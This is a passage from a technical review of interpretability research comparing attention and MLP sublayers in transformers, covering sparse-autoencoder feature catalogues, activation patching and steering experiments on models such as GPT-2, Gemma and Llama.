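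The same paper analyzes training in an attention-only model, which also goes through a stage of giving generic answers. Early in training, the model's output depends on "capital" but not on "France", so it spreads its predictions across all the capitals. Simple, frequent associations therefore seem to be learned first even without an MLP to store them, so early learning is weak evidence that an MLP holds the pattern.

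*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which used synthetic facts, found that prompts with the same answer produced similar MLP inputs and outputs in a small model, while an unrelated fact produced clearly different ones.

The MLP's inputs were already similar, so earlier computation had begun to group the prompts. The finding is compatible with storage in the MLP but doesn't separate it from the effects of that earlier computation.

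*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested whether a transformer would use an MLP that already contained the facts, or would memorise them again in its attention weights. With four changes to the architecture, the transformer used the MLP and reached over 99% on the paper's measure. One change froze the attention value and output matrices to the identity, so the transformer could not store facts in them. Another removed the residual connections. The result shows that a transformer can rely on such an MLP, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary transformer does when it can also memorise the facts in attention.

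You can know where a fact is stored without knowing where to change the behaviour that uses it. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) put every fact into an MLP by hand, froze the MLP and trained only the attention. The prompts look like "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob → ?". The model has to infer the relation that links each pair, name it, and then give Bob's answer.

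Attention learned to put equal weight on the two tokens within a pair and different weights on different pairs. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and a similar pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts through ordinary training. The facts stayed in the MLP and the change in behaviour came entirely from attention, which shows that storing a fact can be separate from selecting it. Because this was fine-tuning, it doesn't show that a steering vector in the same place would work.

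### Topics in models without an MLP

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) gives the theory closest to the second half of the rule. It uses data from Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical model in which each document mixes a few topics and each topic is a distribution over words. The proofs use a simplified version in which every word belongs to exactly one topic. To generate a document, a program chooses some topics, then repeatedly picks one of them and a random word from it. The transformer receives the document with some words masked and is trained to restore them.

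If the visible words are "leash", "kennel" and "vet", the masked word is probably about pets, whatever order the words are in. A model can make this prediction by averaging over the context and raising the score of every word that shares a topic with the visible words. Li and colleagues studied where a one-layer transformer with no MLP and no residual connection would store the knowledge of which words belong together.

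They first froze the attention weights to be uniform and trained only the embeddings. The best embeddings have larger inner products, on average, between words on the same topic. The theorem fixes only the total over each topic, so a solution in which each word resembles only itself also satisfies it.

They then gave every word a fixed embedding unrelated to all the others, so that attention had to learn the topics. The score of word $i$ at a masked position becomes

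$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j A_j\, W^V_{i,\,w_j} + b_i$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $w_j$ is the word there, and $b_i$ is a constant for word $i$. Each entry of the value matrix $W^V$ is the amount by which seeing one word raises the score of another. With uniform attention and a mild penalty on large weights, the best matrix has larger entries, on average, for pairs of words on the same topic. "Leash" then raises the scores of "vet" and "kennel" together. If this matrix is held fixed and the attention weights are trained next, they also come to favour words on the same topic over words on other topics.

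The two stages were introduced for the proof, but they also appeared when the researchers trained all the matrices together. The value matrix grew during roughly the first 400 steps, and the matrices that set the attention weights grew mainly after that. In BERT, an older language model trained on masked text, the embeddings of "frog", "toad" and "lizard" were closer to one another than to those of composers or branches of mathematics.

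These results show that attention can carry topics, and that much of this requires only averaging over the context. The model can store the association between "leash" and "vet" in the embeddings or in the value matrix, and either can compensate when the other isn't trained. An MLP placed after the averaging step could plausibly store it too, just as an MLP can hold facts that attention would otherwise store. Li and colleagues left the MLP out, so their theory can't show that attention is the better site. The task differs from writing a reply, because the model fills gaps in a finished document and never has to keep its own text on topic.

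In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) study when a model trained on two topics will drift from one to the other. They define a topic as a set of priority rankings of possible next tokens, with one ranking for each possible last token. Their model has a single attention sublayer, a value matrix fixed to the identity and no MLP. A token's score is therefore the total attention on all its occurrences in the input.

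If each "dog" receives 2.5 times as much attention as each "tax", and "dog" appears twice, the model switches to "tax" only after "tax" appears more than five times. The general theorem is that a change of topic requires a lower-priority token to appear more often than all the higher-priority ones. Training on a second topic doesn't reverse the first topic's rankings, though it can turn a preference into a tie. Longer inputs make a change of topic less likely, and overlap between the topics doesn't make it more likely.

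In this theory, a topic persists because attention counts the words already in the text. But the model can output only those words, and a single next token can count as a change of topic, so the behaviour is closer to copying than to writing about a subject such as pets. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested current large language models and found that neither longer nor more ambiguous prompts made spontaneous topic changes appreciably more likely. Those tests changed the prompts but not the activations, so they show that topics persist in full-sized models but not which sublayer sustains them.

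## Catalogues of features found in attention outputs and MLP activations

Researchers usually find out what a sublayer of a full-sized language model has learned by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations and labelling the resulting features, which make up a catalogue of that site. The catalogues made so far show a mixture of topics, styles and next-token predictions at both sites. If the rule of thumb described their contents, attention catalogues would hold mostly topics and styles, and MLP catalogues mostly next-token predictions.

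### Three families of attention features

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed catalogue for attention in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on all 12 attention sublayers of GPT-2 Small and on one sublayer each of a two-layer model and Gemma-2B. They took each head's inner vector, before $W_O^h$, and concatenated the vectors of all heads. Because $W_O^h$ is linear, they expected to find the same features as in the attention output. The concatenated vector also shows which head each part comes from.

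Kissane and colleagues checked each SAE by putting its reconstruction back into the model and comparing the prediction loss with the loss after setting the activation to zero. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 with zeros and is 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss. The GPT-2 Small SAEs recovered between 76% and 99%, with about 20 features or fewer active at a time. They warn against using this measure to rank sites. Zeroing the whole residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one sublayer, so a residual-stream SAE gets a better score even if its reconstruction does more harm.

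Two of the researchers then inspected 30 random features per layer and found a clear pattern in 80% of them on average. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8, where 60% of features had a clear pattern, runs from 41% to 77%.

Three families of features appeared in every model. The first is induction features, each of which predicts one particular token because that token followed the current one earlier in the text. The feature for "board" fires on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. At the end of "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", it fires only if "chalkboard" appeared earlier, even though the model confidently predicts "board" without that earlier mention. When the researchers removed this feature from the two-layer model, cases where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the increase in loss.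 An automated search of the same SAE found 586 candidates, about 5% of its active features, and 450 of them passed a test for induction.

Local context features fire over a short stretch of text with a clear end. One fires inside questions that start with "Which" and mainly raises the score of the question mark. High-level context features have no clear end and often stay active for almost the whole text. One for text about pets fires after words such as "dog" or "canine" and raises the scores of other pet words.

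All three families carry information from earlier positions to the current one, as expected from the attention formula, but the behaviours they cover differ widely in scope. The "board" feature is as narrow as a single-token behaviour can be, while the pets feature is close to the whole-response behaviour that the rule assigns to attention.

The families are examples, and the researchers didn't expect them to cover everything in the sublayers. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), an interim report on the same project, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda also acknowledge that they knew from earlier research which families to expect, which made those families easier to spot. The catalogue therefore shows that attention outputs contain topic features, but not how common those features are.

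The same report describes a feature, found incidentally, in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small that predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a". Completing a stock phrase requires detecting two things at once (a number, and then "and a"), which the report says seems like a task for the MLP. Other features in GPT-2 Small predict the next item in a sequence, such as "17" after "15, 16", or a name that has already appeared. The name features were fairly common in small random samples from the later layers. Many of the features found in attention outputs are therefore about single tokens.

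### Tracing a feature to its heads

Because the SAE works on the joined vector, each feature's direction $d_i$ splits into one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues measure the share of head $k$ in feature $i$ by the length of its slice:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a layer had three heads and the slices had lengths 6, 3 and 1, the shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the researchers searched for induction features, they kept only those for which a known induction head had a share of at least 0.6.

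This share depends only on the SAE's weights. A second measure uses the activations on actual text. Before its final non-linearity, the strength of a feature is a sum over heads:

$$s_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the inner vector of head $k$, and $w_{i,k}$ is the matching slice of the direction that the SAE uses to detect the feature. The formula omits constant terms. If we hold the attention weights fixed, each $z_k$ is a sum over earlier positions, so the same arithmetic shows which earlier words made the feature fire.

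One head accounted for 94% of the variance in the "board" feature, and it mostly copied from earlier occurrences of "board". The "Which" feature depended on at least three heads, each accounting for more than 10% of the variance. For the pets feature, the leading head drew on words such as "dog" and "pet", which explained over 90% of the variance whenever the feature was strongly active. A single head can easily produce a topic feature like this, because it only has to attend to earlier words on the topic and copy something from them.

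### The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues also used the first measure to study each of the model's 144 heads, by looking at the ten features with the largest share for that head.

| Layers | Typical features | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens and word pairs | A head whose top six features are all variants of "of" |
| 4–9 | Groups of verbs, kinds of phrase, specific concepts | A head for phrases of reasoning, such as "because" and "for which" |
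| 10–11 | Tense and counterfactuals, then grammatical adjustments and word pairs | A head for "if", "would" and "until" |

Features that track the wider context appear at several depths, including layers 0 and 11. Layer 1 also has features that track particular nouns, such as "film" and "movie". Attention features therefore vary with depth in how broad a behaviour they cover, and some of the narrowest are in the first and last layers.

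Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so about 90% of the heads seem to have at least two roles. The researchers checked one of them without using an SAE. They removed each head in layer 10 in turn and found that the same head mattered most for both copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing web addresses, two unrelated tasks. Switching off this head to stop one behaviour would damage the other.

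The 90% figure depends on what counts as one role. Each of the top ten features of one head in layer 5 tracks a context and raises the scores of words that fit it, but the annotator counted the head as having several roles because the contexts were unrelated. Someone who wanted to steer topics might reasonably call that a single role.

The survey also produced a hypothesis that the researchers could test without relying on labels. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, which had seemed redundant. The top features of one suggested that it works mainly when at least two tokens in a row repeat. The researchers tested this by replacing the first of the repeated tokens in real examples, so that only one still matched. This head's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's stayed at 0.43.

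### Features spread over several heads and layers

Selecting features that come largely from one attention head leaves out those that many heads produce together. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such features in an 18-layer model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Their main tool is the multitoken transcoder, a network trained to predict what a layer does across a whole text. Each of its features has an encoder that reads the residual stream at one position, a mixture of the layer's attention patterns that moves the result to other positions, and a decoder that writes there. The feature therefore describes what information moves and where it goes, whereas a feature from an ordinary attention-output SAE describes only what arrives.

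When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Features also seem to extend across layers. A single SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach a comparable error. If these results hold in larger models, steering a few heads in one layer would often change only part of a feature.

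When the transcoders' target was the residual stream after the whole layer, many features attended only to the current token, much as an MLP processes each token separately. When the target was the attention output alone, far fewer did, but some still did. Attention heads therefore seem to do some computation on the current token alone, too.

### What turns up in an MLP

The best-known MLP catalogue is *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), whose approach Kissane and colleagues followed. It decomposed the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Its SAE recovered 79% of the loss, about as much as the later attention SAEs.

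Some of the features respond to a token in a particular setting, such as "the" in mathematical writing. Others fire across a whole context, such as DNA sequences or text in Arabic script. The language or script of a text is a whole-response behaviour, so even a very small model's MLP contains features that operate at that scale. Because the model has only one layer, its features can affect only the next-token scores, as when the Arabic feature raises the scores of Arabic-script tokens.

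Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction features in MLP dictionaries and suggested that these features might be unique to attention. The two catalogues appear to overlap on other features. Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to diagrams of a model's computation that had shown only features from a network trained to predict MLP outputs. This helped less than they had expected, because the attention features often resembled those already in the diagram or were easy to guess from them. They report this as an impression, not a measured overlap, but it is consistent with the architecture, since an MLP's input includes the output of the attention layer just before it.

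### What makes a feature fire and what it writes

The confusion about sites arises partly because a feature has an input side, which is the pattern that makes it fire, and an output side, which is what it adds to the residual stream. The two sides can differ in size, as these examples show.

| Feature | Site | Fires on | Raises the score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" by induction | Attention | A repeat of the token that came before "board" | "board" |
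| Question with "Which" | Attention | The words of the question | "?" |
| Stock phrase | Attention | A number followed by "and a" | "half" |
| Pets | Attention | Most of the text after a pet word | "dog", "pet", "canine" |
| Arabic script | MLP | Text in Arabic script | Arabic-script tokens |

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) call an MLP neuron's input direction its key and its output direction its value. They sampled ten keys per layer from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked people to look for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most. Lower-layer keys tended to respond to the last words of the text, while upper-layer keys more often responded to its meaning. One key in the top layer, for example, responded to text about television shows.

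"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared the token each value promotes most with the word that followed the strongest example for the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but they matched up to about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That rate is low, though far above chance, and the test is demanding because the MLP output adds up many values and no single one has to determine the prediction.

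An upper-layer neuron can therefore both fire on a topic and promote particular tokens. The rule of thumb seems to describe attention by what activates it ("text about pets") and the MLP by what it outputs ("promotes this token"). But many MLP neurons also fire on topics, and the pets feature in attention also promotes tokens.

The distinction matters because monitoring uses a feature's input side and steering uses its output side. A monitor for text about pets needs a feature that activates on that topic. Steering adds the feature's output direction to the residual stream, so its effect depends on which tokens that direction promotes and how later layers respond to it. A label based on the passages where a feature is strong describes only the inputs it correlates with, so adding the feature may not produce more text of the same kind.

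### How many features directly promote tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the input and output sides of each feature from the weights alone. For the input side, they multiplied the direction the SAE uses to detect the feature by each token's embedding. For the output side, they normalised the direction the feature writes and multiplied it by each token's unembedding vector.

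A feature counts as token-promoting if its output scores pass three tests. Its top ten tokens must be spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 tokens must be concentrated on a few of them. Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each test at the median of one layer, two thirds of the way through Google's Gemma models and at about the same depth in Llama-3.1-8B. On average across layers, about a quarter of features in the Gemma models and about a fifth in Llama passed all three tests.

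| Percentile used as cut-off | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50 (as published) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75 (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The share of features that count as token-promoting depends heavily on the threshold, and the scores have no natural gap where one could be set, so "a quarter" is a convention. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, almost no early features promote tokens, but more than half do in the final layer. Features that recognise particular tokens follow the reverse pattern, with many in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. In the Gemma models, the share of token-promoting features is high at both ends and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so some of its early features may pass the output test because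 they represent the current token.

These SAEs decompose the residual stream, so the figures can't be divided between attention and the MLP. But the figures do suggest that depth strongly affects whether a feature promotes tokens, which is another reason to compare attention and MLP edits within the same layer.

Features that pass the tests can also be broader than a single word. One that passed in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which is closer to a small topic. When Liu and Deng removed token-promoting features one at a time, the score of each feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer. Removing a feature of similar size that failed the tests changed that score by at most about 0.13.

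A feature that promotes no particular token can still affect the output. Liu and Deng also identified features that influence where the next layer's heads attend, and removing them changed the attention weights far more than removing comparison features did. In the Gemma models, most of the features with the strongest links to attention failed the token tests. Labels written from example passages can easily omit this effect on attention.

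### Comparing sites with the same test

Two studies from 2025 applied one test to SAEs at several sites. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used words with several meanings, such as "space", which can mean the place where astronauts walk or a gap between someone's teeth. Its dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share such a word, and in half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences. An ideal SAE would have the same strongest feature at the word when the meaning stays the same, and a different one when it changes.

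Minegishi and colleagues found that in the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small, the attention-output SAE had clearly higher specificity than the MLP and residual-stream SAEs, meaning it was better at giving different features to different meanings. They conclude that attention helps to tell meanings apart. But the same SAE had a lower F1 score, which measures how well an SAE gives the same feature to the same meaning without also giving it to different ones. They also point out that an SAE that picks features at random would have almost perfect specificity, because it would hardly ever pick the same feature twice.

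The result may therefore show only that the strongest attention feature changes easily with the surrounding words, which would make sense for a sublayer that copies from them. If so, the MLP and the residual stream represent a word's meaning more consistently, which is useful for finding or editing one sense of a word.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used SAEs released by Google to compare sites for factual knowledge in Gemma-2. For each fact, they removed the most active features at one site and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. They also measured each feature's interpretability by having a language model predict when it would fire and correlating those predictions with the feature's actual activations.

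| What they removed | Drop, 2B model | Drop, 9B model | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features after the MLP, in the residual stream | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MLP features | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

This result supports the first half of the rule fairly well, since naming the answer to a factual question is close to a single-token behaviour and the MLP features mattered more than those after attention. The residual stream features mattered most, but that is less informative because the stream also contains what earlier layers added. The attention figure has a similar problem, since the paper describes this site as the residual stream after attention, not the attention output. Still, removing those features lowered the answer's probability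 by about half, so the experiment doesn't suggest that facts can be edited only in the MLP.

The gap between MLP features and single neurons is also large. Chen and colleagues explain it by noting that one neuron often responds to many unrelated facts. Someone who tries single neurons and gets poor results may therefore have chosen the wrong unit at the right site. (Some neurons do control a single choice of word, as causal tests show.)

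### Why topics may be missing from a catalogue

None of these studies uses the same method to count topic features at both sites, and an ordinary SAE might not be the right tool for doing so. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla et al., 2026) argues that ordinary SAEs favour token-specific or very local features because their training ignores the order of the text. Since they treat every token as a separate example, they can't use the fact that a passage's meaning usually changes more slowly from one token to the next than its grammar does.

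Kissane and colleagues took activations from stretches of 128 tokens and shuffled them before training the SAE, so that each step would include varied examples. Shuffling makes training more efficient, but it leaves the SAE with no information about which activations came from neighbouring words.

Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAE adds a term to the training objective that encourages some features to stay consistent across adjacent tokens, while the others can change freely. The researchers report that the first group came to represent the text's meaning and the second its syntax, without any labels or loss in reconstruction quality. The added term explains why the first group is consistent, but it doesn't specify that those features should represent meaning.

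If they are right, the many token-level features in existing catalogues come partly from the method used to find them. Training one temporal SAE on a layer's attention output and another on its MLP output would be a fairer test of which holds more topics.

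## Causal tests on single tokens and word choices

A catalogue can show what makes a feature fire, but finding which activations determine a prediction requires an intervention. For a single token, researchers usually patch activations between two prompts that differ in one word. If the rule of thumb is right about single tokens, patching MLP activations should have the largest effects.

### The neuron for "an"

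A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied this choice in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019. They struggled to find a prompt that made "an" the most likely next token. They settled on one that mentions someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64% after this prompt.

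A second prompt replaced "apple" with "lemon", which makes "a" the expected article. Miller and Neo ran the lemon prompt many times, each time restoring one activation from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Here $D$ is the score of "an" minus the score of "a". A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference.

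The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The one in layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the interesting result was layer 31, where restoring the whole MLP output recovered 49% of the difference. Neurons in the same MLP don't affect one another, so Miller and Neo could also restore them one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the thousands of other neurons in the layer added nothing on balance for this prompt.

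The neuron has this effect because its output weights have an unusually large dot product with the vector for "an", so it raises that token's score directly whenever it fires. It could have changed the logit difference just as much by lowering the score of "a" or by passing a signal to a later neuron. Across about 10 million tokens of other text, the model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until "an" was always the top prediction. The relationship was noisy, perhaps because several other neurons also write in the direction of "an".

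The LessWrong post *Do we need sparsity afterall* ranked neurons by their gradient multiplied by the difference in their activation between two similar prompts, and reported that a few of them had a disproportionate influence on the next token. A commenter objected that even random neurons would include a few with large effects, especially after sorting. This objection is weaker for neuron 892, because its weights and its behaviour on other text provide evidence separate from the patching score used to select it.

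The result supports the rule, but only for the last step of the computation. The prompt's last token, "picked", fits apples and lemons equally well, so only attention could have brought information about the apple to that position. According to Miller and Neo, the patching results indicate that this information becomes important there around layer 26, five layers before the neuron fires.

### How an attention head switches a neuron on

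In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for the attention heads that activate next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output direction closely matches the vector of one token. They took the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with a neuron's input direction $w_k^{\text{in}}$ is a sum too. Leaving aside layer normalisation, head $h$ contributes

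$$a_i^{h} \cdot w_k^{\text{in}}$$

Neo and colleagues collected the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average.

One neuron predicts "as". It fires strongly at the end of "as early", "as high", "such" and "so long", since "as" is a likely next token after each. But one of the heads that drive it is active only on the first two. After "as early", the prediction seems to work like this:

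1. The head responds to the comparison and adds a vector to the residual stream at "early".
2. That vector lies partly along the neuron's input direction, so the neuron's activation rises.
3. The neuron adds its output direction, which raises the score of "as".

After "such", the same neuron fires with little contribution from this head. One head activates another neuron, for "number", in rankings (a song that "debuted at number one"), and a different head activates it for phone and passport numbers.

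Because of this split, turning down the "number" neuron should make the word less likely in both settings, while turning down one of its heads should mainly affect one setting. For these words, attention therefore offers the narrower edit, although attention edits are usually considered broader.

However, the heads have weak effects. When Neo and colleagues set a head's output to zero, the probability of the associated token dropped more on prompts where they expected the head to be active. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Other heads may respond to the same contexts or compensate when one is missing.

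Clear cases like "as early as" also seem to be unusual. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what made each head active, then predict the head's activity on new prompts from that description. The average score for GPT-2 Large was about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The study covers only the prompts on which each neuron is most active, so it provides little evidence about what the neurons do when their token is an unlikely continuation.

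### Two rankings from the same layer

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that the model has to put back together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to study how Llama 2 7B does this. They chose words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and forced a split, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream at the intact word. A similarity close to 1 means the model has rebuilt the word.

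Splits with higher similarity also change the model's predictions less often. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", for example, the model predicted "raft" next, apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

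Busigin and Pinter paired word splits that work with word splits that fail. The two words share their last piece in about 6,400 pairs and their first piece in about 6,250. They copied one activation at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, then measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word.

| Shared piece | Split that works | Split that fails | Attention output, layer 1 | Best MLP output |
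|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | err + or | 53% of the gap | 28% (layer 2) |
| First | fo + lder | fo + od | 1% of the gap | 53% (layer 1) |

Without a patch, the similarity to the successful word is about 0.43, and a perfect patch would raise it to 0.95. Closing 53% of that gap brings it to roughly 0.71. (The layers are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

Attention has by far the larger effect in one row and almost none in the other, although the model and the task are the same. When two words share their first piece, the attention heads copy almost the same information from it, so the two attention outputs are nearly identical and swapping them changes very little. When the words share their last piece, everything that distinguishes them at that position has to arrive through attention. Patching locates differences between two runs, and the choice of prompts largely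 determines where those differences are, so the 1% doesn't mean that attention is unimportant for "folder".

In the same study, three heads account for most of the attention effect and together close 39% of the gap. The vectors they write point only slightly towards the finished word, so attention seems to supply information used to form the word rather than the word itself. Setting the layer-1 MLP output to zero reduced the similarity for successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and scaling the output back up restored the similarity smoothly. The MLP appears to combine the information from attention with the word piece already at the position.

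Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, although the process took more layers in some. The 53% in the second row supports the rule of thumb, because it is good evidence that MLPs are important for processing individual tokens. But the experiment tested how a model processes a word in its input, and someone editing a model usually wants to change the next word it outputs.

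### One head and one neuron for a verb

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies how Google's Gemma 2B predicts "has" or "have" after phrases such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager". The verb has to agree with "executive", several words back. The paper uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

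They used two measures, which emphasise different sites. Patching gives an activation's total effect, including everything that later layers do with it. The direct effect counts only what a component itself adds to the logit difference. For an output vector $c$, and leaving aside the final normalisation, it is

$$c \cdot (u_{\text{has}} - u_{\text{have}})$$

One attention head in layer 13 stood out from the others in its total effect. The MLPs in layers 13 to 16 had the largest direct effects, especially the layer 13 MLP, where a single neuron (number 2069) was responsible for much of the effect. Someone using only one of these measures might choose to edit attention based on total effect, or the MLP based on direct effect.

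The head and the neuron are two steps of one mechanism. The head conveys whether the subject is singular or plural, and the neuron promotes the matching verb forms. Gemma's MLPs are gated, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. Neuron 2069 promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when it is negative. The head's output has a positive dot product with the neuron's input direction for plural subjects and a negative one for singular subjects.

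Ferrando and Costa-jussà then steered the head using the direction along which its output varied most across the English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output at the last position of Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the opposite. The other likely tokens stayed mostly the same. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the same method flipped the verb when the subject was plural, but only weakened the preference for the singular verb when the subject was singular.

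This is strong evidence against reserving attention for broad behaviours, because editing one head at one position was enough to change one word. It doesn't show that attention was the better site, since the researchers did not try to steer neuron 2069. But the order of the sublayers matters here, because the same vector added to the MLP output of layer 13 would have arrived too late to affect neuron 2069 and could have affected only later layers. The algebra predicts a noticeable gap between the two sites in this kind of layer.

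### A preference measured by one letter

Researchers can also measure a broad disposition through a single token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B weighs the present against the future. A typical prompt offers $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, names a time horizon such as eight months, and asks for option a or option b. The preference could affect a whole plan or essay, but the patching experiment measures only the choice of letter.

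Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention output of layer 24 had the largest average effect, followed by the MLP outputs of layers 35 and 31 and the attention output of layer 21. These four had clearly larger effects than the remaining components. A gradient-based method applied to different prompts also gave the largest peak at layer 24, with a smaller one in layers 31 to 35.

An attention output can therefore have the largest effect on a single answer token, but two of the top four sites are MLPs. The ranking also doesn't show whether attention matters because a preference about time is a broad trait, or because the amounts, delays and deadline are all earlier in the prompt and have to reach the position where the model answers. The agreement results make the second explanation plausible, since choosing between "has" and "have" involves no broad trait and still depends on an attention head.

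A related task in the same paper fits that reading. Each prompt described a goal and asked whether it was short-term or long-term, so the model had to infer the time horizon from the goal's meaning. Layer 24's attention was important again, but so were the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, which had not stood out in the test of the preference itself. Those earlier MLPs may compute the horizon before attention moves it, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

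Rios-Sialer and colleagues also steered the model with a vector from a linear probe. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by up to about 3.4. It also shifted open-ended replies from immediate problems towards longer-term strategy. The probe itself was most accurate at layer 26, later than the layers where steering worked best.

The preference is not very coherent, which limits what we can learn from its location. When the deadline was between one and five years, only the six-month option could pay out before it, yet the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. The localisation results come from one small model and mainly from prompts about money.

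### Promotion and suppression at both sites

Listing several answers is harder than giving one because the model has to recall all of them and avoid repeating itself. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They applied the unembedding matrix to each attention and MLP output at the last position to see which tokens each output promotes or suppresses.

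Suppose the model has already named Los Angeles and must now name another American city. In the middle layers, attention mainly brings information about the country to the last position. MLPs then raise the scores of all the cities, including Los Angeles. From about layer 28, both the attention and MLP outputs lower the score of Los Angeles. An MLP can't directly access earlier positions, so it presumably relies on information that attention has brought to the last position.

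Attention and MLP outputs both promote some tokens and suppress others, and their roles change with depth. In the middle layers, attention raised the answers' scores a little, most clearly for cities, but the MLPs raised them much more. In the final layers, both promoted cities that the model had not yet named.

Yan and Jia tested these roles by adding noise to the subject's tokens and then restoring individual activations, a method researchers also use to trace facts before editing weights. Restoring attention activations helped most at the last position in the middle layers, while restoring MLP activations helped most at the subject's tokens in early layers and at the last position in late layers. At their peaks, both kinds of restoration raised the probability of the answer by around 0.55 or more, so neither attention nor the MLPs played a minor role.

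The study covers only lists in which all three answers were correct. For Llama, these were 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, so the mechanism may differ for facts that the model recalls less reliably. Yan and Jia explain the model's normal behaviour and do not compare edits. Their results still suggest at least two ways to remove one city from a list, either by weakening the MLP outputs that promote it or by strengthening the late attention outputs that suppress it.

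### Learning which activations to scale

Patching usually tests one activation at a time. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, instead trained an edit to many activations at once and let the training decide which of them to use. Each activation $h$, at a given layer, position and site, gets one learned number $\alpha$:

$$h' = h\,(1 + \beta\,\alpha)$$

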